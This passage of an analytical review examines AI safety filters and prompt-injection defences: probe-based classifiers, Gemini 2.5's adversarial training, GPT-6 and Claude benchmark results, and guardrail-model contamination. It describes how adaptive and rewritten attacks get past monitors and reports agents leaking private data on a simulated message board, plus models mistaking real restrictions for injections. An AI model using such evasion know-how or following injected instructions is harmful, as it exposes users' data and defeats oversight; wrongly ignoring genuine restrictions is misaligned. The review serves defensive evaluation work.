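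Finding no universal jailbreak against the final system is weaker evidence of its robustness than it seems. Four attacks on the old filters worked on all eight questions. At that rate, 198,000 prompts would yield 1.1 such attacks on average, and none about a third of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also don't report any expert attempt on the final system like the one that beat the two-stage version.

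The false-alarm results are easier to interpret, since live traffic provides far more data. Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records what a filter would block without blocking it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the original study. The drop is about a third when measured against the old filters in the table, and the final system flagged a larger share of traffic than either intermediate version. The traffic came from different periods and models, so small differences between these rates may not mean much.

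### Google's tests on unfamiliar prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect harmful hacking requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the prompt, using activations from a single layer in the middle of the network. Harmful hacking requests are hard to filter because they look much like ordinary defensive work, and even like everyday programming.

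The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. Only 41 were conversations that became harmful over several turns. Kramár and colleagues kept three kinds of attack out of training: harmful requests inside very long prompts, published jailbreaks, and requests rewritten by another language model. They also left these attacks out of the data for setting thresholds, whereas Anthropic had tuned its first filters partly on the jailbreaks it reported results for.

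The long prompts were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe gives each token a score $s_j$ and must somehow combine all these scores into one. Two simple ways are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{j}\,s_j$$

Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 and the other 899,950 tokens score −1. The average is about −0.999, so the harmful request makes almost no difference. The maximum is 10, which catches the request, but a harmless prompt of the same length then has 900,000 chances to trigger a false alarm.

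Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design for further tests. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and uses the highest average. The table shows the percentage of each kind of attack that some of the designs missed. The last column shows the percentage of harmless long prompts they wrongly flagged.

| How the filter reaches its score | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Published jailbreaks | Rewritten requests | Harmless long prompts flagged |
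|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Learned weighting of all tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 7.8 |
| Best ten-token window (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 1.7 |
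| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

A better design largely solved the problem of long prompts. The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks after training only on shorter prompts, compared with 88% for the ordinary learned weighting. Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive. (The automated search received some long prompts as feedback, so its result on them isn't fully held out.)

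The selected probe missed a smaller share of published jailbreaks than of plain harmful requests. Jailbreak wording may itself look suspicious, which would make a request easier to catch. But the probe that used a simple average missed 70% of the same jailbreaks, so a probe needs the right design as well as the right training examples to generalise to them.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and two-fifths of rewritten requests. The small number of multi-turn examples in training may explain some of these misses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given written instructions to act as the filter itself, missed far fewer of both types, but it flagged 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 7% for the selected probe.

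The miss rates depend heavily on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues first used a scoring rule that gave less weight to missed attacks, then changed it because the probes were missing too many. The change raised the share of ordinary short prompts that the selected design flagged from 0.2% to 0.7%, and lowered the share of rewritten requests it missed from 70% to 42%. Even 0.2% is four times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged. The two companies' figures cover different subjects and kinds of traffic, but a probe like Google's would probably miss more attacks if it had to meet Anthropic's false-alarm rate.

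Google also combined the probe with a stronger filter. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never blocks a request without a second check. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either filter alone. The improvement is uncertain, though, because the error ranges overlap and Kramár and colleagues chose the best setting using the test data.

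### Attackers with more than one try

Kramár and colleagues originally designed the rewritten requests as an adaptive test. A language model had ten tries at rewriting each request and was told after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. Ten tries with this feedback worked no better than ten independent first tries, so the researchers simplified the test to a single try. The figures in the table therefore come from a fixed set of rewritten prompts, although the study calls it "adaptive red teaming".

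An attacker who could keep trying would succeed more often. After some automated tuning of the attacking model's instructions, a single try succeeded 26% of the time. If every request were equally vulnerable, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some requests are harder than others, but still well above 26%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

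Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text filters because an attacker can't easily control a model's internal activations. Google's results offer limited support for this. Its probes compared well with Gemini on long prompts and published jailbreaks, but a language model that just reworded the request often got past them. Karne's probes also missed most of the indirectly worded requests that Gemma answered. Anthropic's probe did much better on its red-teaming data, perhaps because it read the answer as well as the prompt, used every layer of the neural network, and covered subjects that are easier to separate from ordinary work. Neither company published a test in which people attacked a probe with no other filter behind it.

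### Filters in current products

Google has put probes for detecting hacking requests into public versions of Gemini, though Kramár and colleagues don't report how well the deployed probes work. Anthropic's most detailed recent account of its filters is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Fable 5.2, released in November, also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as strong.

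Fable 5.1's hacking filters have the same two-stage structure as the system Cunningham and colleagues described in January. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier, which decides whether to block it based partly on the probe's output. The first stage of the January system looks for jailbreak attempts, while OpenAI's looks for biology as a topic. Fable 5.1's first stage seems closer to OpenAI's. A topic filter doesn't need to recognise the style of an attack, which may help it catch new kinds, but an attacker can still try to disguise the topic.

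To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about hacking and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red teaming. Anthropic had left such attacks out of the later version of its first filters, and it doesn't explain why it uses them again. It also doesn't report results on attacks absent from training.

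Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's hacking ability. Its filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than the filters on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, so after a false alarm the user often gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

In Anthropic's internal adaptive test, an attacking model can call the guarded model up to 400 times, is told when the filters block it, and can go back and try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon.

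Trajectory Labs, which also tests models for developers, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from the model alone. Their effort was small compared with the earlier bounty's 1,736 hours, in which the only serious failure took 30 hours to find. In four sessions they did get a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied critical parts of it. A filter that reads only Fable 5.1's conversations can't detect what another model contributes.

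## Gemini 2.5: training an agent to ignore instructions hidden in data

The filters at Anthropic and Google screen for dangerous subjects, but a prompt injection is usually an instruction to do something ordinary. Current models don't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from text they are only supposed to read, and a filter outside the model doesn't fix that weakness. Google tried to reduce it by adversarially training Gemini 2.5 on injections that had worked. Shi and colleagues first gave the trained model a static test, with injections developed for its predecessor, Gemini 2.0, and then an adaptive test, with new injections developed against Gemini 2.5 itself.

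Shi and colleagues attacked the model, mostly in its smaller Flash version, without the other guardrails that surround the public versions of Gemini. An attacker would probably succeed less often against those public versions.

### How Google measured success

An agent acts by writing function calls, which are commands that other software carries out. In each test, the user makes a harmless request, such as asking for a summary of the latest email, and the text the agent retrieves contains an injection. The conversation also contains an invented secret (a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token). The attack succeeds only if the agent makes a function call that sends the correct secret to the attacker. A program can check this by looking for the secret in the call, whereas jailbreak results usually depend on a grader's opinion of what is harmful.

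The attacker doesn't know the secret or the rest of the conversation, so a single injection has to work in many different conversations. Google created 2,000 conversations for each scenario. It developed injections on some of them and measured success on 500 others. For each attack method $m$, the reported rate is that of the best injection the method found:

$$\max_{a\in A_m}\;\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}S(a,c_i)$$

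Here $A_m$ is the set of injections that the method found, $c_i$ is a test conversation, and $S(a,c_i)$ is 1 if injection $a$ succeeds in that conversation and 0 if it fails.

Google used three automated attack methods. In two of them, a language model writes an injection in ordinary language and repeatedly revises it, using a branching search in one and a critic model in the other. The third searches for machine-generated strings. In every scenario, at least one method succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of conversations, and finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

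### Making the training data

Google began with a large set of realistic conversations in which an agent uses tools for tasks such as fetching email or summarising a document. The conversations varied in the tools, the earlier discussion and the private information at stake. Without this variety, the model might have learned a defence that worked only in a few settings.

Google then placed injections in these conversations. It found strong examples with the three attack methods and had a language model use those examples to write many thousands more. It used only injections that made the model follow the malicious instruction. Hu and colleagues' results on jailbreaks also support this kind of selection.

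To get a corrected response to each injection, Google then reran the conversations with a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. Another model compared each response with the user's request, without seeing the retrieved text. Google removed responses that made little sense as answers to the request, because the agent had probably followed the injection. In the remaining examples, the agent did only what the user wanted, such as summarising the email.

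Gemini generated the corrected responses, so they were close to what the model would normally write. This lowered the risk that training on them would damage its other abilities. Google fine-tuned the model on these examples and also trained it with reinforcement learning on injections, which doesn't need corrected responses.

Google also kept the test conversations and secrets out of the training data for both the email and calendar scenarios. The training data included the function for sending email but not the one for changing calendar events, so only the calendar scenario tests the model with an unfamiliar tool.

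### Old injections and new ones

For the static test, Google used 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools, none of which were used in training. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

Google then ran the three attack methods against Gemini 2.5. These are the success rates, in per cent, for stealing a passport number:

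| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with a branching search | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Rewriting with a critic model | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Machine-generated strings | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The best injection still worked in more than half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had used only the static test.

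Only part of the gap between 18% and 94.6% comes from the attacker's ability to adapt. The static figure is an average over many injections, while each adaptive figure is the success rate of the best one. Suppose that 10% of the old injections always worked on Gemini 2.5 and the others worked 9% of the time. The average would be about 18%, but an attacker who tried several would soon find one that always worked. The two tests also used different tools, and the static test included other kinds of secret. Static tests would be more informative if developers also reported the success rate of the best injection.

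The fall from 92% to 18% doesn't measure the effect of training very well either. Attacks developed for one model often work less well on another, even if nobody has trained the second model to resist them. To isolate the effect, Google would need to compare Gemini 2.5 with a version that had the same training except for the injections. The comparison with Gemini 2.0 could also understate the benefit. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability probably made the rewriting attacks more effective, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following injected ones. Google has run these tests on successive Gemini models since early 2024, and robustness hasn't improved in step with ability.

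The training didn't consistently increase the number of queries needed to find an attack. The branching search took 4,320 queries to find its best calendar injection for Gemini 2.0 but 2,160 for Gemini 2.5. For the method with a critic model, the number rose from 540 to 1,560 in the email scenario but fell in the calendar one. The searches involve a good deal of chance, so small differences mean little.

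The problem extends beyond Gemini. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, three of which train models on attacks. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### What the average reduction includes

Shi and colleagues report that training reduced the attack success rate by about 47% on average. This matches the mean of the six drops in the table, measured in percentage points:

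$$\frac{46.2+25.4+70.6+5.4+37.2+98.6}{6}\approx 47.2$$

Relative to the original rates, the mean reduction is about 54%. Both averages depend heavily on the machine-generated strings, which account for about 60% of the total drop. The success rates of the two rewriting methods fell by only 29 points on average. An attacker can choose the method that works best, and that method's success rate fell by 46 points in the email scenario and 5 in the calendar scenario.

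HarmBench's R2D2 model showed a similar pattern, but its training used only strings. Google trained Gemini on injections from all three methods, so Gemini's result needs another explanation. Strings may be easier to recognise because they look unlike anything a person would put in an email, whereas a rewritten injection can resemble a normal message.

The zero in the calendar scenario may also exaggerate the protection. Before training Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues tried the three methods against eight other defences around Gemini 2.0. In eight of the 24 combinations, adaptive attacks did worse than attacks developed without the defence. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give an automated search a poor signal, so it misses attacks that exist. This may be why the string search failed on Gemini 2.5. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence by itself that a defence works,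 and developers should also try attacks developed against other models.

### New tools with the same attack methods

An injection can be unfamiliar because it exploits a tool missing from the training data, or because the attacker wrote it in a way the model hasn't encountered. Google's calendar scenario tests only whether the model generalises to a new tool. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same attack methods in training and testing, and say that any protection against other methods is "unquantifiable".

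The results for the new tool were mixed. Protection against strings carried over completely. Against rewriting with a critic model, the success rate fell by 38% of its original value for both the familiar and the unfamiliar tool. Only the branching search showed a large difference between the tools, with the success rate falling by 46% for email and 5% for the calendar.

This might mean that the model learned something specific to email, or that the calendar scenario is easier to attack. On Gemini 2.0, the other two methods succeeded much more often with the calendar than with email. The branching search succeeded almost every time with both, so its results couldn't have shown a difference in difficulty. Because the table includes only one tool from each group, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

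To test the other kind of generalisation, Google could have trained on two of the methods and attacked with the third. If training on strings and one rewriting method had protected against the other rewriting method, that would suggest the model had learned to ignore instructions in retrieved text, however the attacker phrased them. The scenarios were also narrow in other ways, since the attacker needed just one extra function call and the injections were mostly text, although Gemini can also read images, audio and video.

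### Adding a warning to the prompt

The warning that Google used to produce corrected responses can also serve as a defence in its own right. Shi and colleagues tested it against the branching search in the calendar scenario, where the trained model had done worst:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (Gemini 2.0) | 100% |
| Training (Gemini 2.5) | 94.6% |
| Warning (Gemini 2.0) | 10.8% |
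| Training and warning (Gemini 2.5) | 6.2% |

The training and the warning together did better than either alone. If they had failed independently, about 10.2% of attacks would have passed both (0.946 × 0.108), but only 6.2% did. Layers often miss the same attacks, though there is no sign of that here. However, the two rows with the warning come from different models, so Gemini 2.5 might have responded better to the warning even without the training. Shi and colleagues report no test of this.

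The warning came after the retrieved text, just before the model's response, and this position seems to matter a great deal. Another defence, which put a description of prompt injections and some examples before the retrieved text, was only marginally successful.

Google trained the model on responses that Gemini had produced with the warning in place, in effect teaching it to behave as if the warning were always there. In the calendar scenario, against the strongest attack, the training hardly produced this behavior. The trained model without a warning leaked the passport number nearly nine times as often as the older model with one.

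A developer can't add the warning everywhere, though, because it forbids the model to reveal private information, and a user may want an assistant to send a passport number to an airline. The warning also names the harm that the test measures, so the 10.8% result is weak evidence about injections that delete files or move money. Shi and colleagues think the warning probably overfits to their simple scenarios and may do worse against an attack that needs several function calls.

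They conclude that adversarial training is necessary but insufficient. A model needs some ability to judge whether an instruction is malicious, but a developer should assume it will sometimes judge wrongly. They recommend combining training with system-level defences such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component. Such a defence can limit the damage from an injection without recognising it, so it doesn't depend on having seen similar attacks.

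### Whether training made Gemini less useful

Earlier studies often found that adversarial training made models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues argue that developers can avoid this with enough care. Their main evidence is that the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 at launch on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers, and matched other top models. Google kept its usual training process and way of choosing the final version, and judged the results good enough to include the injection data in Gemini's standard training mixture.

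The score is reasonable evidence against a large loss of general ability, but it can't rule out a small one, since Google reports no score for the same model without the injection data. The score also comes from a chat test, and an agent trained to resist injections is more likely to go wrong when it uses tools. For example, a user might ask an agent to follow the steps in a colleague's email, and a model that had learned to ignore every instruction in retrieved text wouldn't follow them. Shi and colleagues don't report a test on retrieved text with instructions that the user does want followed, which would be the equivalent for agents of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes.

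### Results from 2026

OpenAI now trains its main models against an automated attacker, much as it did with the Atlas agent. The attacker, GPT-Red, is a language model that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI used as much computation to train it as for some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a general text predictor into a finished product.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in a test that also uses GPT-Red, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

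Astra improved less in an outside test. Gray Swan collects injections through public competitions, including one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes. From two rounds in 2026, Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% on Astra, about a threefold reduction.

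The two tests count attempts differently, but this doesn't explain the gap. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 is

$$1-(1-p)^{15}$$

Success rates of 27.0% and 8.5% then correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a reduction by a factor of about three and a half. One explanation is that training against GPT-Red helps most against GPT-Red's own attacks. The Gray Swan attacks may also be harder to train against, since people wrote them for a competition and the company picked them for a benchmark. The threefold improvement is still substantial and suggests that at least some of the training carries over to attacks from another source.

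OpenAI does hold some attacking models out of training for its jailbreak tests. One held-out model wrote half of the prompts in the static test. The multi-turn test also used held-out attackers, which OpenAI says were quite different from those it had trained on. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. Google's calendar scenario did not test this kind of generalisation, although OpenAI describes no held-out attackers for prompt injections. OpenAI's attackers wrote the static jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so these prompts share a weakness with Google's 1,799 old injections.

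Anthropic's models have lower success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far, and Claude Opus 5 then improved on it, according to figures from the news site The Decoder. These are the success rates after 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
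| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |

The two companies may not have used the same selection of attacks or the same safeguards, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two. The benchmark is also static. Its attacks date from the first months of 2026, and developers who have seen them or similar ones can train later models to resist them. Google's experience suggests that an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 would succeed more than 2.0% of the time, but the benchmark can't measure how much more.

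Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, up to 2.3% of all such situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Even a much lower failure rate might be worthwhile to an attacker who can plant the same injection on many web pages.

Results for one model can vary with the type of task. VentureBeat reported that injections against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each try had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded in all of them within 200 tries. About a fifth of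 the scenarios therefore seem to have been much harder to attack than the rest.

An older Gray Swan comparison tested a later Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported attack success rates of up to 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Against Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. These figures aren't comparable with the 2026 ones because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. They do suggest that adaptive attacks, which succeeded against Gemini 2.5, were still a problem for Google's next generation of models.

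The most capable model in a family may also be much more robust than the one most people use. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October, paying users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news article by 鲍, reports from OpenAI's system card that Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and Luna 95.80%. Luna's failure rate of 4.2% is 20 times Astra's and slightly above that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

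A model that scores well on injection tests can still behave badly when instructions arrive in another form. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a simulated message board whose posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resisted 96.23% of injections, followed these instructions 52% of the time. Astra never did, though it interacted with the board in 27% of the trials. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in normal use. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also trained against GPT-Red, and this training evidently didn't teach it to distrust instructions from every outside source.

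Training can also make a model too suspicious. 鲍 reports that when OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 models respect restrictions, such as a denial of access, the models sometimes mistook the restrictions for prompt injections. Outside a test, an agent that had learned to ignore instructions from anyone but the user could make the same mistake and ignore a genuine security restriction.

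## Ten guardrail models tested on public and newly written prompts

The old injections made Gemini 2.5 look safer than it was because attackers could write better ones. Developers may also have trained their models on public test sets. This is called benchmark contamination, which means that test prompts, or close copies of them, have entered a model's training data. For example, the page for Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, a small detector of prompt injections, lists among its data sets a public collection of jailbreaks that researchers also use to test guardrail models.

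Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this problem by running ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public sets and 145 newly written ones. The public prompts consisted of 800 harmful ones, mostly jailbreaks from two collections, and 500 harmless ones from ordinary conversations. The new prompts consisted of 135 harmful ones, many presented as business or research questions, and 10 harmless ones.

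### How much of the gap comes from the mix of prompts

Every model for which Young reports both scores did worse on the new prompts. The first three columns give the percentage of prompts labelled correctly and the difference in percentage points. The last column is an estimate, calculated from Young's totals, of how far the catch rate fell on harmful prompts alone.

| Model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap | Gap on harmful prompts alone |
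|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
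| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 39 to 47 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

The tenth model, a community version of Llama Guard, caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall. Young does not give separate scores for the public and newly written prompts.

The last column differs so much from the one before it because 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. All ten models were better at passing harmless prompts than at catching harmful ones, so they would have scored lower on the new part even if its prompts had been no harder. Suppose a filter catches a share $H$ of harmful prompts and passes a share $B$ of harmless ones in both parts. The gap in accuracy is then

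$$\left(\frac{135}{145}-\frac{800}{1300}\right)(B-H)\approx 0.32\,(B-H)$$

Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones, so the mix alone would produce a gap of about 24 points, nearly all of the 26.2 that Young reports. For Qwen3Guard, the mix accounts for only about 3 of the 57.2 points. (The estimates are ranges because Young doesn't report how each model did on the ten new harmless prompts. Each range covers every possible result.)

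Young recommends judging guardrail models mainly by this gap and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best at generalising. But that model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either part and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. A small gap doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a filter that guessed at random would have no gap. IBM's other model, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, has a much larger gap, but it would probably be better for most developers because it classified nearly as many of the new prompts correctly and far more of the public ones.

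The mix also affects a comparison of model sizes. The smaller Llama Guard and the smaller ShieldGemma both scored higher overall than their larger versions, and Young suggests that larger models may memorise more. The two Llama Guard models differ mainly in how readily they flag a prompt. The smaller one caught 57.6% of harmful prompts but passed only 64.1% of harmless ones. Averaging the two rates gives nearly equal scores, 60.9% for the smaller model and 59.6% for the larger. The smaller ShieldGemma still leads its larger version by about five points.

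### Memorising or harder prompts

Because there are so few new prompts, each score on them has a margin of error of about 8 points. Qwen3Guard's gap is too large to be due to chance, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's could be entirely due to it.

A better explanation for the large gaps is that the new prompts were harder. The public set JailbreakBench consists of blunt requests, such as one for a phishing email. Young's new prompts mostly avoid openly harmful language and give a professional reason for asking. On average, the models mislabelled 96.8% of the 28 prompts with a business framing. Karne's guardrail models also caught fewer requests as the wording became less direct, even though the aim stayed the same. Young wrote the new prompts expecting them to be difficult, and lists this as a possible source of bias.

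Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One is a question about how a company would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and another is a bereaved customer's request for a refund after the deadline. Both belong to categories that Young treats as attacks. Young also counts it as a miss when a filter passes a "boundary case", such as a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and the filters passed 88% of these cases. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but there is no reason for a general-purpose guardrail model to enforce a shop's returns policy. Training a filter to block all these prompts would probably increase over-refusal.

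The results for different public sets also count against memorising as a general explanation. On average, the ten models mislabelled 9% to 28% of JailbreakBench prompts, depending on the subject, but 55% and 57% of the prompts in the two jailbreak collections, although all three sets were public. Young also found 291 prompts that defeated at least seven of the ten models. Only 145 of the prompts tested were new, so at least 146 of the 291 were public and developers could have trained on them.

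Memorising is more plausible for Qwen3Guard. It caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts, including most of the old jailbreaks that defeated other filters, but only about a third of the newly written harmful prompts. It may have been trained on the public collections or similar ones, or it may have learned a lot about jailbreaks and little about professional pretexts. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. The warning that contamination can inflate scores fourfold or fivefold comes from research on software-engineering benchmarks and isn't an estimate for guardrail models.

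Young also changed the template that presents each prompt to the guardrail model. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point across seven templates, which Young takes as a sign of "true semantic understanding". This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the model had overfitted, but the test prompts stayed the same, so a model that had memorised them could also have scored consistently. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points, so some of the differences between models may come from the templates.

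To separate memorising from difficulty, a tester would need new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones. Let $a$ be the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches. The gap between plain public prompts and new prompts with a professional framing is then the sum of two differences:

$$\underbrace{\big(a_{\text{public, plain}}-a_{\text{new, plain}}\big)}_{\text{effect of earlier publication}}+\underbrace{\big(a_{\text{new, plain}}-a_{\text{new, framed}}\big)}_{\text{effect of the framing}}$$

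The new plain prompts should match the public ones in subject, length and bluntness. If a filter caught 91% of both, memorising would explain none of the gap in Young's study. If it caught 91% of the public prompts but 40% of the new ones, memorising would be the likely cause. Young's study has no such matched set, so it measures only the total gap, not how much of it comes from memorising.

The tester would also need harmless prompts in each style. Young's ten are too few to measure false alarms, because a filter that allowed all ten could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 26% on such prompts, at 95% confidence. Developers who control the training data can test more directly by leaving out a whole data set or a technique and then checking the filter on it, as Fomin did with data sets and Anthropic did with techniques.

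### Guardrail models that answered the request

Two of the ten models sometimes answered the prompt like an ordinary chatbot instead of labelling it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. When asked for an example of fake news, one of them wrote the article. Young warns that this makes the guardrail itself a source of harmful text.

In most safety stacks the user never sees what the guardrail model writes, so the larger danger may be that it gives no readable label. The surrounding software must then either let the request through, which has the same effect as missing an attack, or block it, which treats an odd but harmless prompt as an attack. A developer can avoid this by reading the model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" directly instead of letting it write freely.

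### A detector tested on a different task

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, make a stronger claim about memorising. They tested Protect AI's injection detector on two sets of prompts and measured its F1 score, which combines two rates:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and $R$ is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The detector scored a perfect 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, JailbreakBench's list of requests. Neves and colleagues call this evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

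But the second set, JBB-Behaviors, measures a different task. Half of its prompts are plain harmful requests, with no hidden instructions or jailbreaks, and the other half are harmless. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a model that detects prompt injections in English and states that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A plain request for a phishing email is harmful, but it isn't an injection, so the detector is right to label it injection-free. We should therefore expect a working injection detector to score low on this set.

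Neves and colleagues report the zero as the best score over all thresholds, but it also can't be that, because a detector that flagged all 200 prompts would have $P=0.5$ and $R=1$, for a score of 0.667. The zero probably comes from a fixed threshold at which the detector flagged none of the harmful prompts. GuardNet, which Neves and colleagues built, scored 0.714 on the same set, only a little better than flagging everything, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

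Neves and colleagues had the 50 prompts written for their own project, so Protect AI almost certainly hadn't trained on them, and the perfect score doesn't show memorising either. But they acknowledge that the language model may have reproduced well-known attack patterns, which would make the set easy.

A fairer test uses other prompt injections. astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, a page for a modified version of the detector, reports that the original scored 0.537 on a public set of 116 prompts. It raised no false alarms but caught only 36.7% of the injections. Further training on examples from the same collection raised its catch rate to 81.7%. The test is small and comes from a developer with a competing version, but it suggests that the detector generalises poorly from one collection of injections to another, which is a much milder conclusion than a collapse from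 1 to 0.

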